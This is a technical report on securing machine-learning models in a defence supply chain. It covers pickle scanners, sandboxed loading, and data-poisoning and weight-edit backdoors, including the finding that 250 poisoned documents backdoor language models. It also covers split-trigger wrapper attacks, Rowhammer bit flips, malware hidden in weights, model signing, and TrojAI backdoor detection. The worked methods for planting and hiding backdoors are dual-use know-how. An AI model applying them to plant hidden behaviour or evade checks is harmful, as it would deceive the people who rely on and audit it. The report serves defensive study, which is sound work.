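A scanner inspects a file and reports what it finds, and a person then decides whether to load the file. Many scanners compare the functions named in a pickle file with a list. If the scanner uses a deny-list of functions known to be dangerous, it misses any dangerous function not on the list. Scanners that use an allow-list of functions known to be harmless flag everything else, including functions that legitimate models need.

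Researchers have repeatedly got malicious files past scanners, some by using functions missing from a deny-list and others by exploiting differences in how the scanner and the loader read the same file. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) describes an automated search for such differences between implementations of pickle.

Qin and colleagues compared three existing scanners with their own, DITTO, on 959 benign and 92 malicious models:

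| Scanner | Method | Files it could scan | Benign files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | deny-list | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | both lists | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | allow-list | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | traces how the file uses each function | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

Fickling's allow-list contains little more than Python's basic types, so it flags nearly every real model. The error rates exclude files that a scanner failed to read, which favours ModelScan, because it could not read a fifth of the files. *Beyond F1* (2026), another evaluation of model scanners, measures how often each scanner finishes a scan as well as how often it is right. This seems sensible, because a user who sees no warning may well assume that the file is clean.

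DITTO judges a function by how the file uses it, not by its name. It lets the normal loading software, such as PyTorch, find the pickle inside the file, then takes over before the pickle runs. DITTO carries out the routine instructions itself. For a risky one, it records what the instruction would have done and continues with a symbol in place of the result. It then discards every step unconnected to a risky operation, which in one malicious model reduced 258 recorded steps to two. Finally, a language model judges whether the remaining steps look like ordinary model loading.

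This avoids many of the false alarms over getattr. All three older scanners flagged a YOLO model that uses getattr, but DITTO passed it because the model only used the function to fetch a part of the detector.

But DITTO's verdict depends heavily on the language model it uses. Qin and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and DITTO caught all 92 malicious files in each of three runs. With GPT-4.1-nano, an older and smaller model from OpenAI, it missed 24. The missed files were demonstrations that did things like print a message, so the smaller model may have applied a stricter definition of malicious. With Google's Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, DITTO made no errors. Of the 20 false alarms over the three DeepSeek runs, seven contradicted the language model's written reasoning.

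An attacker could also hide text in the file to mislead the language model into classifying it as safe. This failed against DITTO in the one attempt that the team describes, but a single attempt is weak evidence. The test set may also favour DITTO, since about two thirds of the files came from the team's own search for weaknesses in the older scanners. A DITTO scan takes about 4 seconds, compared with a quarter of a second or less for the older scanners. The team used DeepSeek through an online service, so the drone unit would need a copy of the language model on its own network.

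### False alarms in a large collection

When malicious files are rare, even a scanner with a low false-positive rate can raise far more false alarms than real ones. On a hypothetical hub with a million files, 100 of them malicious, a scanner that catches all 100 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise 9,999 false alarms, about 100 for every malicious file. At 15 minutes per flagged file, an analyst would need about 2,500 hours to check them all, which is more than a year's work. DITTO's false-positive rate of 0.7% would still produce about 7,000 false alarms, and PickleScan's 28.7% would produce about 287,000.

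The contractor has a much smaller problem. If it downloads 20 models a year, a 1% error rate would mean one false alarm every five years if errors were random. But the older scanners repeatedly flag YOLO models for the same harmless function, so a contractor that works with YOLO may get used to ignoring the warning.

### Running the model and watching it

Another way to avoid false alarms is to watch the model run on an isolated machine, as Ali and Case did. An early tool of this kind, ModelTracer, looked for a few suspicious actions, such as starting a program or opening a network connection. In Kellas and colleagues' test, it missed 40 of the 84 malicious files, partly because it did not flag file reads or writes.

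*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) instead lists what a safe model does. Almost everything a program does to the rest of the computer goes through system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. The team's tool, RE-MOAT, groups these calls into actions and compares them with a list of expected actions. Each of the main libraries has separate lists for loading a model and for using it to make predictions. The lists have only 27 different entries in all, because models built with the same library behave similarly. The team derived the lists from 600 models it generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face.

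RE-MOAT detected all 31 demonstration attacks in testing, without rules written for any of them. One attack used a flaw in PyTorch's weights-only mode. The tested version took effect when someone used the model, after loading had finished, so a tool that monitored only loading would have missed it.

The team then loaded 77,974 model files from Hugging Face. RE-MOAT flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious. With no false alarms in this sample, the true false-alarm rate is probably below 0.004%, or fewer than about 40 false alarms in the hypothetical million files. But nobody checked the files that RE-MOAT had passed, so the number of missed attacks is unknown. The team had set aside another 12% of the files because they needed extra software to run.

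On the models from the PickleBall study, RE-MOAT made no errors by its team's own definition of "malicious", but by the earlier definition it missed 21 of 80 malicious models. Eighteen of those only printed a message or did something similar, and most of the other three failed to run or needed a further step to do harm. It is reasonable not to count a printed message as an attack on the computer, but a stranger's file that runs any code should worry the contractor, because the next version could do more.

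RE-MOAT has no defence against code that stays harmless while it is being observed or until a certain date. It would probably also miss code that changes the weights in memory as the model loads, as the Sleepy Pickle attack did, because this requires no unusual system calls. PyTorch's weights-only mode should stop that attack, which relies on functions outside the permitted list, so the two defences work well together.

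RE-MOAT also only records violations and does not stop them, so the contractor has to use a machine whose loss would do little harm. A suitable sandbox has no network connection, no saved passwords and no drone imagery. Linux can block whole types of system call for a single program, but the simplest filters cannot easily distinguish harmless file access from harmful access. The contractor can load the pickle in the sandbox, save the weights as safetensors, copy out only that file and erase the machine. The new file will not contain the hidden program, but it will keep any changes the program made to the weights.

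### Why pickle persists, and what conversion would cost

Between early 2023 and March 2025, monthly downloads from popular Hugging Face repositories containing pickles rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion, according to figures cited in *PickleFuzzer*. The total overstates how much people rely on pickles, because about 1.7 billion of those downloads came from repositories that also offered safetensors, and the count doesn't show which file people used. Repositories with only pickles still had more than 400 million downloads a month, and they included 29 of the 100 most popular.

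Pickle remains in use mainly because it is convenient. A developer who switches to safetensors must store the architecture, class names and training settings separately. Model publishers also keep old pickle files online so that existing users' software keeps working.

For a defence programme with many old models, most of the work of converting them to a safer format would be getting them to load. Some need a version of PyTorch or Python that nobody has installed any more, and the code that defines the architecture may have changed or gone missing. In the PickleBall tests, one PyAnnote model failed because it used a class that was only an empty stub in the current library. Conversion should not change any weights, but somebody still has to show that the new version gives the same outputs on the same test images, and the new file probably needs fresh approval on a classified network.

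A hypothetical programme with 200 old models, each taking one day to convert and two to test and approve, would need 600 working days, or between two and three years for one person. Models whose architecture code is missing could take much longer. It makes sense to start with models that came from outside and those that other units will load. Models that the programme trained itself and has kept under its own control can be converted later, provided a patched version of PyTorch can load them in weights-only mode.

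## Altering what a model does: poisoned data, edited weights and hardware faults

If someone has already taught the vehicle detector to ignore trucks with a certain marking, a copy saved as safetensors will ignore them too. An attacker can make such a change by altering the training data, the finished weights, the code around them or the memory of the computer that runs the model.

### Backdoors from poisoned data

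A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Suppose an attacker wants the detector to miss any truck with a white diamond on its roof. The attacker adds the diamond to some of the training pictures of trucks and labels those pictures "no vehicle". Training then has to reduce two losses at once:

total loss = L(clean pictures, true labels) + λ · L(pictures with the diamond, "no vehicle")

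The first term keeps the detector accurate on ordinary pictures, and the second teaches it the backdoor. λ sets the weight of the second term. An attacker who controls the training program can choose λ directly, while one who can only add pictures to the dataset controls it by how many poisoned pictures they add. If poisoned pictures make up a share p of the dataset, λ equals p/(1 − p), so 100 poisoned pictures in a set of 10,000 give a λ of about 0.01.

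The two goals hardly conflict, because almost no clean picture contains a white diamond. A network with enough weights can achieve both, and its score on an ordinary test set barely changes.

A well-known early demonstration is *BadNets*, which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg published in 2017. In the example that Smith and Ingram reproduce, a model mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when it has a yellow square on it. The maker of a backdoor can pick any convenient pattern, because training teaches the model to respond to it, whereas the attackers in the sticker attack on a road-sign classifier described earlier had to search for a pattern that the model already got wrong.

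The attacker may not have to edit the images. Smith and Ingram cite a 2023 result by Jha and colleagues, who planted triggers by changing only the labels. Someone hired only to label the drone imagery could therefore be a threat.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. To test this, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). They trained the larger models on proportionally more text, usually about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight.

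The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a made-up keyword, then several hundred random tokens. The team wanted the model to write normally until the keyword appeared and then produce gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Under the old assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1% of the training text, the largest model would have required about 260 million tokens, roughly 600 times as many.

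λ was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, yet the backdoor worked about equally well. One likely reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn. Another is that training on text without the keyword does little to undo what the model learned from the poisoned documents. The team also suspects that a model needs a certain number of updates that include poisoned examples, because packing many of them into the same batch made the attack less efficient.

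Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The study also tested one behaviour more harmful than gibberish, though only in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered most, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The model usually ignored phrases that merely resembled the trigger, so a tester who guessed almost the right phrase would probably have noticed nothing.

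Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger, then trained it on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor faded slowly, and the rate depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the earlier training. They tried only three mixtures and found no clear rule.

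They also left open whether a backdoor from the original training would survive the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors can survive. In its experiment, three models of 0.6 to 4 billion weights went through poisoned original training and then a clean version of the later stages, which turned them into agents that operate a computer's command line. The result may not hold for the leading developers' models, which are larger and are trained for much longer after the first stage.

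For most attackers, the harder part is getting poisoned data into the training set. Anthropic points out that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could add more poisoned text by making that page longer. The drone imagery is classified, so an outsider can't add to it. But the contractor started from a public model, and anyone who could influence that model's training images could have poisoned it. Souly and colleagues also note that companies often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary might infiltrate.

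An enemy has another opportunity if the drone unit retrains its detector on recent footage, because the enemy partly controls what the drone films. It could park marked trucks in the open for weeks. An analyst would still label them as trucks, which should defeat the simple attack described above, but the enemy would have put images of its choice into a classified dataset without breaking into anything.

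The figure of 250 comes from language models and does not show how many pictures would poison an image detector. The finding that a large dataset is not protection in itself may still apply to image detectors. A contractor who dismisses a 0.1% labelling error rate as harmless noise accepts 100 wrong labels in a set of 100,000 pictures. Those errors are much more dangerous if they all involve the same white diamond than if they are random.

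### Editing the weights directly

An attacker who can write to the model file doesn't need to retrain the model. It is enough to replace one layer's table of weights W with

W′ = W + uvᵀ

Here u and v are lists of numbers, and uvᵀ is the table whose entry in row i and column j is uᵢ times vⱼ. Mathematicians call this a rank-one change because every row of the added table is a multiple of the same list, v. For an input x, the effect on the layer is easy to work out:

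W′x = Wx + u(v · x)

The quantity v · x measures how strongly the input x matches the pattern v. The layer adds a multiple of u to its original output when the input matches, and leaves the output unchanged when v · x is zero. The attacker chooses v to set which inputs trigger the change and u to set how the output changes.

Suppose a layer receives three numbers that measure wheels, a gun barrel and a white diamond. It calculates a vehicle score with the weights (2, 1, 0) and a background score with the weights (0.5, 0, 0). The attacker chooses v = (0, 0, 1), which responds only to the diamond, and u = (−3, 0), which lowers only the vehicle score.

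| Picture | Input x | Vehicle score before | Vehicle score after | Background score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | (1, 0.3, 0) | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Truck with diamond | (1, 0.3, 1) | 2.3 | −0.7 | 0.5 |

After the edit, the detector classifies a truck with a white diamond as background and treats all other trucks as before. A real network represents the diamond across many inputs rather than as a single number, so v has many entries and the edit changes many weights slightly. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the attacker can alter a million weights by choosing only 2,000 numbers.

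An ordinary accuracy test can easily miss this. Accuracy can change by no more than the share of test pictures whose answers change, so if 2 pictures in a test set of 5,000 happen to contain something like the diamond, it falls by at most 0.04 percentage points. A second round of honest training could easily change it by more. In real edits, ordinary pictures also match v slightly and their scores shift a little, so the attacker has to find a pattern that the trigger matches strongly and common pictures hardly match at all.

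Researchers have edited models' weights to cause targeted errors. Smith and Ingram cite 2023 work by Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, who changed the weights of face-recognition networks so that the networks failed only on specific people. They also cite Grimes and colleagues, who edited large language models in 2024 to poison concepts in them. The Sleepy Pickle attack is another example, although it edited the weights only in memory.

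Gilkarov and Dubin (2025) point out in *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense* that Hugging Face scanned for dangerous pickle files and known viruses, but that neither check could detect an attack on a model's weights.

Some attacks take effect only when engineers shrink the model, for example by storing its weights in 8 bits. This rounds each weight to the nearest available value. If the available values are 0.01 apart, 0.0149 becomes 0.01 and 0.0151 becomes 0.02, so a difference of 0.0002 grows to 0.01. In a model nobody has tampered with, the rounding errors point in random directions and mostly cancel out, so a thousand errors of 0.004 typically add up to about 0.13. An attacker can choose the original weights so that all the errors point the same way and add up to 4.

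Smith and Ingram cite several studies that exploit rounding in this way in language models and object detectors. The contractor could test such a detector thoroughly at full precision and find nothing wrong, so the tests need to be repeated on the 8-bit version used in flight.

### Changes to the calculation and the surrounding code

An attacker can also leave every weight alone and change the calculation that uses them. In a format that stores the computation graph, the attacker could replace the model's answer f(x) with

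y = (1 − g(x)) · f(x) + g(x) · t

where g(x) is 1 if the picture contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and t is the answer the attacker wants. This takes only a few extra steps of ordinary arithmetic, so even ONNX's restricted set of operators does not rule it out. Fine-tuning may not remove the addition either, since it normally adjusts the weights and leaves the structure of the graph as it is.

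An attacker also has simpler options in the software outside the model. A detector usually gives each possible vehicle a confidence score, and other code discards everything below a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, the operator sees a truck that scores 0.85. If an attacker raises the threshold to 0.9 in the settings file, the truck disappears from the screen, although the detector still found it.

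In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) study how an attacker might disguise such a change in systems built on language models. They divide the surrounding software into wrappers (scripts that prepare the model's input and format its output) and metadata (settings files that the wrappers read). An obvious trigger in either is easy for a reviewer to find, so they split the trigger between the two.

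Their wrapper contains some innocent-looking text, called the marker. The settings file contains two hashes, short fingerprints calculated from longer data. When the system runs, the wrapper calculates one hash from the marker and a secret key, and another from its own text after removing comments and extra spaces. If both match the stored hashes, the wrapper alters the model's finished answer. Otherwise it passes the answer on unchanged.

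A reviewer who opens the settings file finds only two random-looking strings, which are common in software. The second hash also makes the attack harder to investigate. If an analyst adds a line to the wrapper to see what it does, the hash no longer matches and the wrapper behaves normally.

Arif and colleagues tested this on 15 models with harmless changes such as adding a banner to the answer. The trigger mechanism made the right decision every time and added less than 0.5% to the running time. Scores on most standard tests hardly changed. For example, accuracy went from 84.3% to 86.0% at sorting news articles and from 91.3% to 90.8% at judging the mood of film reviews. Only image captions scored noticeably worse, because the banner became part of the caption, and the score recovered once the team removed the banner.

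The results for defences are harder to interpret. On the five models the team examined most closely, the altered output got through in 91% to 100% of cases without a defence and in 68% to 82% with one. One of the defences was a digital signature that covered the weights but not the wrapper or the settings. There is no obvious reason for this signature to affect a wrapper attack, yet for one model the success rate fell from 98% to 75% with it. The team attributes such differences partly to how each system displays and processes the text, so the percentages probably don't measure the strength of the defences alone. A signature over the whole bundle of files would block the attack.

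The secret key is a practical weakness of the method. Neither file contains the key, so somebody has to supply it on the victim's computer, for example as an environment variable. An attacker who can do that already has some access to the machine. A version without the key would be easier to carry out but also easier to detect.

A script can change text that passes through it, and a check of the weights alone would miss the change. It would also miss tampering with the code that rescales the drone's camera images.

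### What one flipped bit does to a weight

The weights can also change after the computer has loaded a genuine file, because memory sometimes fails. A computer commonly stores a weight in 32 bits. One bit holds the sign, eight hold an exponent e, and 23 hold a fraction f. The value is

± (1 + f/2²³) × 2^(e − 127)

For the weight 0.5, the fraction is 0 and the exponent is 126, since 2⁻¹ is 0.5. In binary, 126 is 01111110. Changing one bit can have very different effects:

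| Bit that flips | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit (126 becomes 254) | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second-highest exponent bit (126 becomes 62) | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit (126 becomes 127) | 1 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.50000006 |

Flipping the lowest bit of a weight changes it by roughly one part in ten million, which is too small for any test to detect. Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 makes the weight so large that it outweighs everything else in the sum. That bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, so almost any weight in a typical network can be damaged this way.

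### Rowhammer on graphics cards

An attacker can deliberately flip bits in memory with a technique called Rowhammer. Memory chips store bits as small electrical charges, arranged in rows. When a program reads the same row repeatedly, charge can leak from neighbouring rows until a bit there changes. The attacking program needs no permission to access the neighbouring data, which may belong to someone else.

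Engineers had known of the problem in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to show it on a separate graphics card, the kind of processor that runs most large models. On an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card, an attack had to activate a row of memory at least 12,300 times between automatic refreshes, which came about every 23 milliseconds. The researchers found eight bits they could flip in the four sections of memory they tested.

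The researchers then attacked five image classifiers that used 16-bit weights. The attacking program shared the card with the victim's program. It reserved memory, found a bit it could flip, and released that memory so that the victim's model would be loaded into it. Then it flipped the bit. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit weight changes 0.5 to 32,768.

One such flip reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, from 80.26% to 0.02%. The other four classifiers also fell to 0.12% or less, about what random guessing achieves with 1,000 classes. The attackers couldn't choose exactly which weight they would hit, so they made 50 attempts per model, and these figures are the lowest accuracies that resulted. Eight attempts were typically enough to destroy more than 99% of a model's accuracy.

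Flips in the fraction bits had almost no effect, causing a drop of at most 0.08 percentage points. The team also tried 32-bit models but found no flip in the right position, so the experiment did not reproduce the jump from 0.5 to 1.7 × 10³⁸, although the arithmetic is correct. They expected a longer search to find such a flip.

An attack like this is easy to notice because the detector gets everything wrong. The damage exists only in memory, so reloading the file repairs it. Subtler effects may be possible with more flips and better control. The GPUHammer paper cites earlier work that used bit flips to plant backdoors. Coalson and colleagues reported in 2025 that 25 or fewer well-chosen flips could remove a language model's safeguards.

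The 2025 experiment assumed that the owner had switched off the card's error-correcting code (ECC), extra stored bits that let the hardware repair a single flipped bit. NVIDIA recommended switching ECC on, which stopped the attack but slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. This is no longer enough for some cards. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) improved the method and obtained between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA cards, up to 23,500 times as many as before.

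With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall within the same 16 bytes. The code can detect two flipped bits but cannot repair them, and three can pass unnoticed. On an A6000 with ECC on, the improved attack caused about one unrepairable error an hour, and each error stopped every program on the card until someone reset it. The team also took full control of the host computer in an attack that lasted less than two minutes, after four days of preparation. An intruder with that control could rewrite a model in memory.

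The attack caused no bit flips on the newer cards the team tested that had the same type of memory (GDDR6), or on cards with two other types, including the high-bandwidth memory common in data centres.

In all these experiments, the attacker could already run a program on the same graphics card. That is realistic for a cloud service or a training server that several contractors share. It is much less likely on the drone, where the vehicle detector may be the only program using the processor. A hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit added to a chip before delivery, would not need a program on the card, but the attacker would need access to the chip's design or manufacture. Smith and Ingram list model corruption and backdoors among its possible uses.

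### Hiding malware in the weights

The low-order bits of a weight matter so little to the model that someone can use them to store other data. Replacing the lowest 8 bits of a 32-bit weight changes its value by at most about 0.003%, and those 8 bits can hold one letter. An attacker could therefore hide the word "hello" in five weights. To store the "h", whose standard code is 104, in a weight of 0.5, the attacker would change the weight to about 0.5000062.

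Even a small model, such as one of the satellite classifiers mentioned earlier with about 125,000 weights, could hold 125 kB of hidden data at one byte per weight. That is more than ten times the size of the Hugging Face file that opened a reverse shell. A model with 0.8 billion 32-bit weights could hold 800 MB. The model would almost certainly work as before, since engineers accept much larger changes when they shrink weights to 8 bits. The method works less well with 16-bit weights because they have only 10 fraction bits, and replacing 8 of them could change a weight by up to 25%.

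The hidden bytes do nothing by themselves. The loading software treats 0.5000062 as a number, and the processor multiplies it with brightness values like any other weight. The malware can run only if a separate program collects the lowest bits of the right weights, assembles them in order and starts the result. That program could be a pickle, a wrapper script or something already on the machine. If the contractor uses trustworthy code to load a safetensors file, the hidden malware does not run.

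Hiding malware this way is therefore useful mainly for getting a large program past a scanner. The part that has to run openly can be a few lines long, while the suspicious part looks like ordinary weights. Gilkarov and Dubin mention that changing bits at random or storing the weights at lower precision can destroy hidden data without anyone having to find it. The contractor already does the latter when it prepares the 8-bit version for the aircraft.

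### Which attacks are realistic

| Method | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Ability to add training examples or change labels |
| Edited weights | Ability to write to the model file or to memory, and enough knowledge of the model to choose the edit |
| Altered graph, wrapper or settings | Ability to write to the files delivered with the weights |
| Bit flips through Rowhammer | A program running on the same vulnerable graphics card |
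| Malware hidden in weights | Ability to write to the model file, and separate code on the target computer |

In the laboratory experiments described here, researchers attacked systems they had set up themselves. The real malware on Hugging Face did not need to change a model's answers. Criminals can make money from stolen passwords, but few would profit from a detector that overlooks one kind of truck. A hostile army would benefit from one, so attacks on public sites may be a poor guide to what a military model will face.

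An intruder who can write to the detector's files could change the confidence threshold, but a reviewer could spot that by reading the settings file. Editing the weights takes more work, but a reviewer can't find the change by reading them, so an intruder who wants it to last for years may prefer this method. For an enemy who can't reach the files, poisoned data is the most plausible method in the table. It also has to begin earliest, possibly before the contractor has chosen which public model to download.

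## Checking a model for tampering

Nobody can find an edited weight by reading a model file, so the drone unit has to check its detector in other ways. It can use ordinary cryptography to confirm whether the file is the one the contractor released, but finding out whether that file was sound in the first place is much harder.

### Hashes and digital signatures

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as a given one, so changing a single weight from 0.5 to 0.50000006 would give the detector's file a different hash.

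If the contractor published the hash beside the file, users could detect a damaged download, but an intruder who replaces the file can often replace the hash too. A digital signature prevents this with a pair of linked keys. The contractor signs with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

RSA, an older signature scheme, works with remainders. Suppose the public key is 3, the private key is 7, both sides divide by 33, and the file's hash is 4. The contractor calculates 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The unit calculates 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash of the file it received. If an intruder changes the file and its hash becomes 5, the signature still gives 4, so the check fails.

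The intruder would need the private key to sign the altered file. Anyone can work out the key in this example, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody knows how to factor with today's computers.

### Signing a whole model

The wrapper attack by Arif and colleagues shows why a signature should cover all of a model's files, not only the weights. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. It works as follows:

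1. The signing program calculates a hash for every file in the bundle, such as the weights, the settings and any scripts.
2. It writes the hashes into a list and signs the list with the private key.
3. It saves the list and the signature in a separate file, so the model itself stays as it was.
4. The recipient's program checks the signature on the list, recalculates every hash and compares the results.

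The software for signing and checking models reached version 1.0 in April 2025, as Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the package page for a release that October, still lists the project as "Alpha". NVIDIA, the clearest adopter, has signed all its own models in its public catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF counts Kaggle, Google's model hub, among the sites that have integrated the format, but HiddenLayer, which helped develop it, calls the Kaggle work a prototype.

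Google (2025) says a signature is meant to show that a model is "exactly the model that was created by the developers". The signature cannot show what happened to the model before they signed it. If a contractor unknowingly trained a detector on poisoned images, the contractor would sign the poisoned detector and every signature check would succeed.

A signature also covers only the exact bytes of the signed files. When an engineer converts the detector to 8 bits for the aircraft, nearly every byte changes and the contractor's signature no longer matches. The engineer has to check the original, convert it on a trusted machine and sign the result, so that the unit can check the file that runs on the aircraft.

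### Verification on a disconnected network

Checking a signature takes only the files and a public key, so the unit can do it without a connection. The public key has to arrive by a route that an intruder cannot also control, such as a different courier from the one who brings the models. Maruseac and colleagues list options that suit this arrangement, including an organisation's own certificates and a private copy of Sigstore, an open-source signing service.

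Stolen keys are a bigger problem. If someone steals the contractor's private key, the contractor revokes it, and connected computers can look up the revocation within hours. But the drone unit has to import a signed list of revoked keys by hand. If couriers bring the list once a month, the unit could keep accepting the thief's forged models for about a month. The list should carry an expiry date, and the unit should refuse new models after that date, because an enemy who can't forge the list may still be able to delay it.

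Revocation also casts doubt on the models the contractor signed before the theft. A timestamp from an independent service would show which signatures are older than the theft. Without one, the contractor has to sign them all again. Even if the key is secure, an intruder could reinstall an old detector with a known flaw, since its signature remains valid. The unit can prevent this by keeping its own list of hashes for the models it currently permits.

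None of these checks covers changes made in memory after the model is loaded, such as bit flips caused by a Rowhammer attack. The unit could hash the weights in memory every hour and run a fixed set of test pictures. That should catch a hardware fault, but an intruder who controls the whole computer could fake the results.

### How TrojAI tested backdoor detectors

In 2020 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme to study whether anyone can find a backdoor in a finished model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. NIST trained collections of clean and backdoored models. Research teams submitted detection programs, and NIST ran them on models the teams had not seen. The first rounds of testing used image classifiers, and the programme reached language models in 2024.

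The main score was the AUC, the chance that a detection program rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1.

Teams converged on two approaches. The first calculates statistics about the weights, such as their average, their largest value and the singular values of each layer. Singular values measure how strongly a layer's weights stretch its inputs in different directions. A program then learns from known examples which statistics are associated with backdoors. In the earlier example of a three-input layer, the attacker's rank-one change raises the largest singular value from about 2.3 to 3.8. In a layer with thousands of inputs, ordinary variation could easily hide such a change.

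The other approach, trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each wrong answer t that an attacker might want, the program looks for a pattern δ that minimises

L(f(x + δ), t) + c · size(δ)

averaged over many clean pictures x. The first term is small when the pattern makes the model answer t, and the second penalises large patterns. If one small patch changes the answer on most pictures, the model probably has a backdoor.

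Reese and colleagues give AUCs for both approaches in five of the same rounds:

| Models tested | Weight statistics | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detectors | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Object detectors | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The last row matters most to the drone unit. Judged by weight statistics, a clean object detector looked more suspicious than a backdoored one in about a quarter of comparisons.

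Trigger inversion did better on object detectors but was slow, because the program has to search many combinations of objects, wrong answers and positions. Older tools took an average of 50 hours per model, but teams had 10 minutes. The program ODSCAN cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising combinations early. On 594 object detectors, about half of them backdoored, its accuracy was 94%, compared with 61% for adapted older tools. ODSCAN looks for patches that turn one kind of object into another, so the unit would probably have to adapt it to find a white diamond that makes a truck disappear.

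Clean models can also be hard to tell from tampered ones. The search can often find a patch that fools a clean object detector more than half the time, while the reconstructed trigger of a real backdoor may work only 50% to 70% of the time. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses in clean models "natural" Trojans, which arise when a model learns a shortcut, such as recognising cows by the grass around them. For the drone unit, such a finding is only partly a false alarm, because an enemy who finds the patch can paint it on a truck even if nobody planted the weakness.

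### Testing behaviour

A tester could also try possible triggers. This works when there are few candidates, such as the markings a particular army uses, but not when the trigger could be any text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five tokens, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take roughly ten billion years.

One of the more successful TrojAI methods avoids guessing by training several "student" models to imitate the suspect model on clean examples. These examples don't contain the trigger, so the students are unlikely to learn the backdoor, and statistical differences between them and the original can reveal it. The method doesn't require a collection of known backdoored models, which the drone unit is unlikely to have.

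### Language models

For language models, the most successful team searched for the reply an attacker had planted instead of the trigger that produces it. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to reply with a fixed sentence praising someone called Michael. After this training, the model tends to complete the sentence when given its first word, even without the trigger. The team's program, BAIT, therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a reply to many ordinary prompts, and checks whether the model assigns high probability to the same continuation across them.

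On 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted older methods. It scored 1.00 in TrojAI's language-model round. But the backdoors in these tests had fixed target sentences. BAIT would probably miss a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code or random gibberish, because there is no single sentence to recover.

Weaker backdoors can also be harder to detect. The official test included only models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later used models with less reliable backdoors to retest the four detectors that had scored 1.00, and the worst score fell to roughly random guessing, though this test used only 12 such models. In an earlier round with question-answering models, the typical drop in score was under 0.05. Still, an attacker who can present the trigger many times may accept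 a backdoor that works only occasionally.

Defenders can also check a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. The TrojAI evaluators averaged the activations for inputs that set off a backdoor, subtracted the average for other inputs, and used the difference as a direction d. A new input with activations h then gets the score d · h. For half of the backdoors, the best layer gave an AUC of at least 0.993. Calculating d requires examples of the trigger, so the method is better suited to watching for a known backdoor than to finding an unknown one.

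TrojAI did not cover language models much larger than 7 billion weights, and Reese and colleagues describe today's largest models as an unsolved security problem. In the tests described earlier, GPT-6 Astra flagged poisoned models from their weights, but those models were also small.

A detector's success in one round also did not reliably predict success in the next. Several did well on one set of image classifiers but badly on another, and many were sensitive to details such as the learning rate used in training. The drone unit might need hundreds of clean and backdoored vehicle-recognition models to tune a detector for its own aircraft. One TrojAI training set contained 288 networks for street signs alone.

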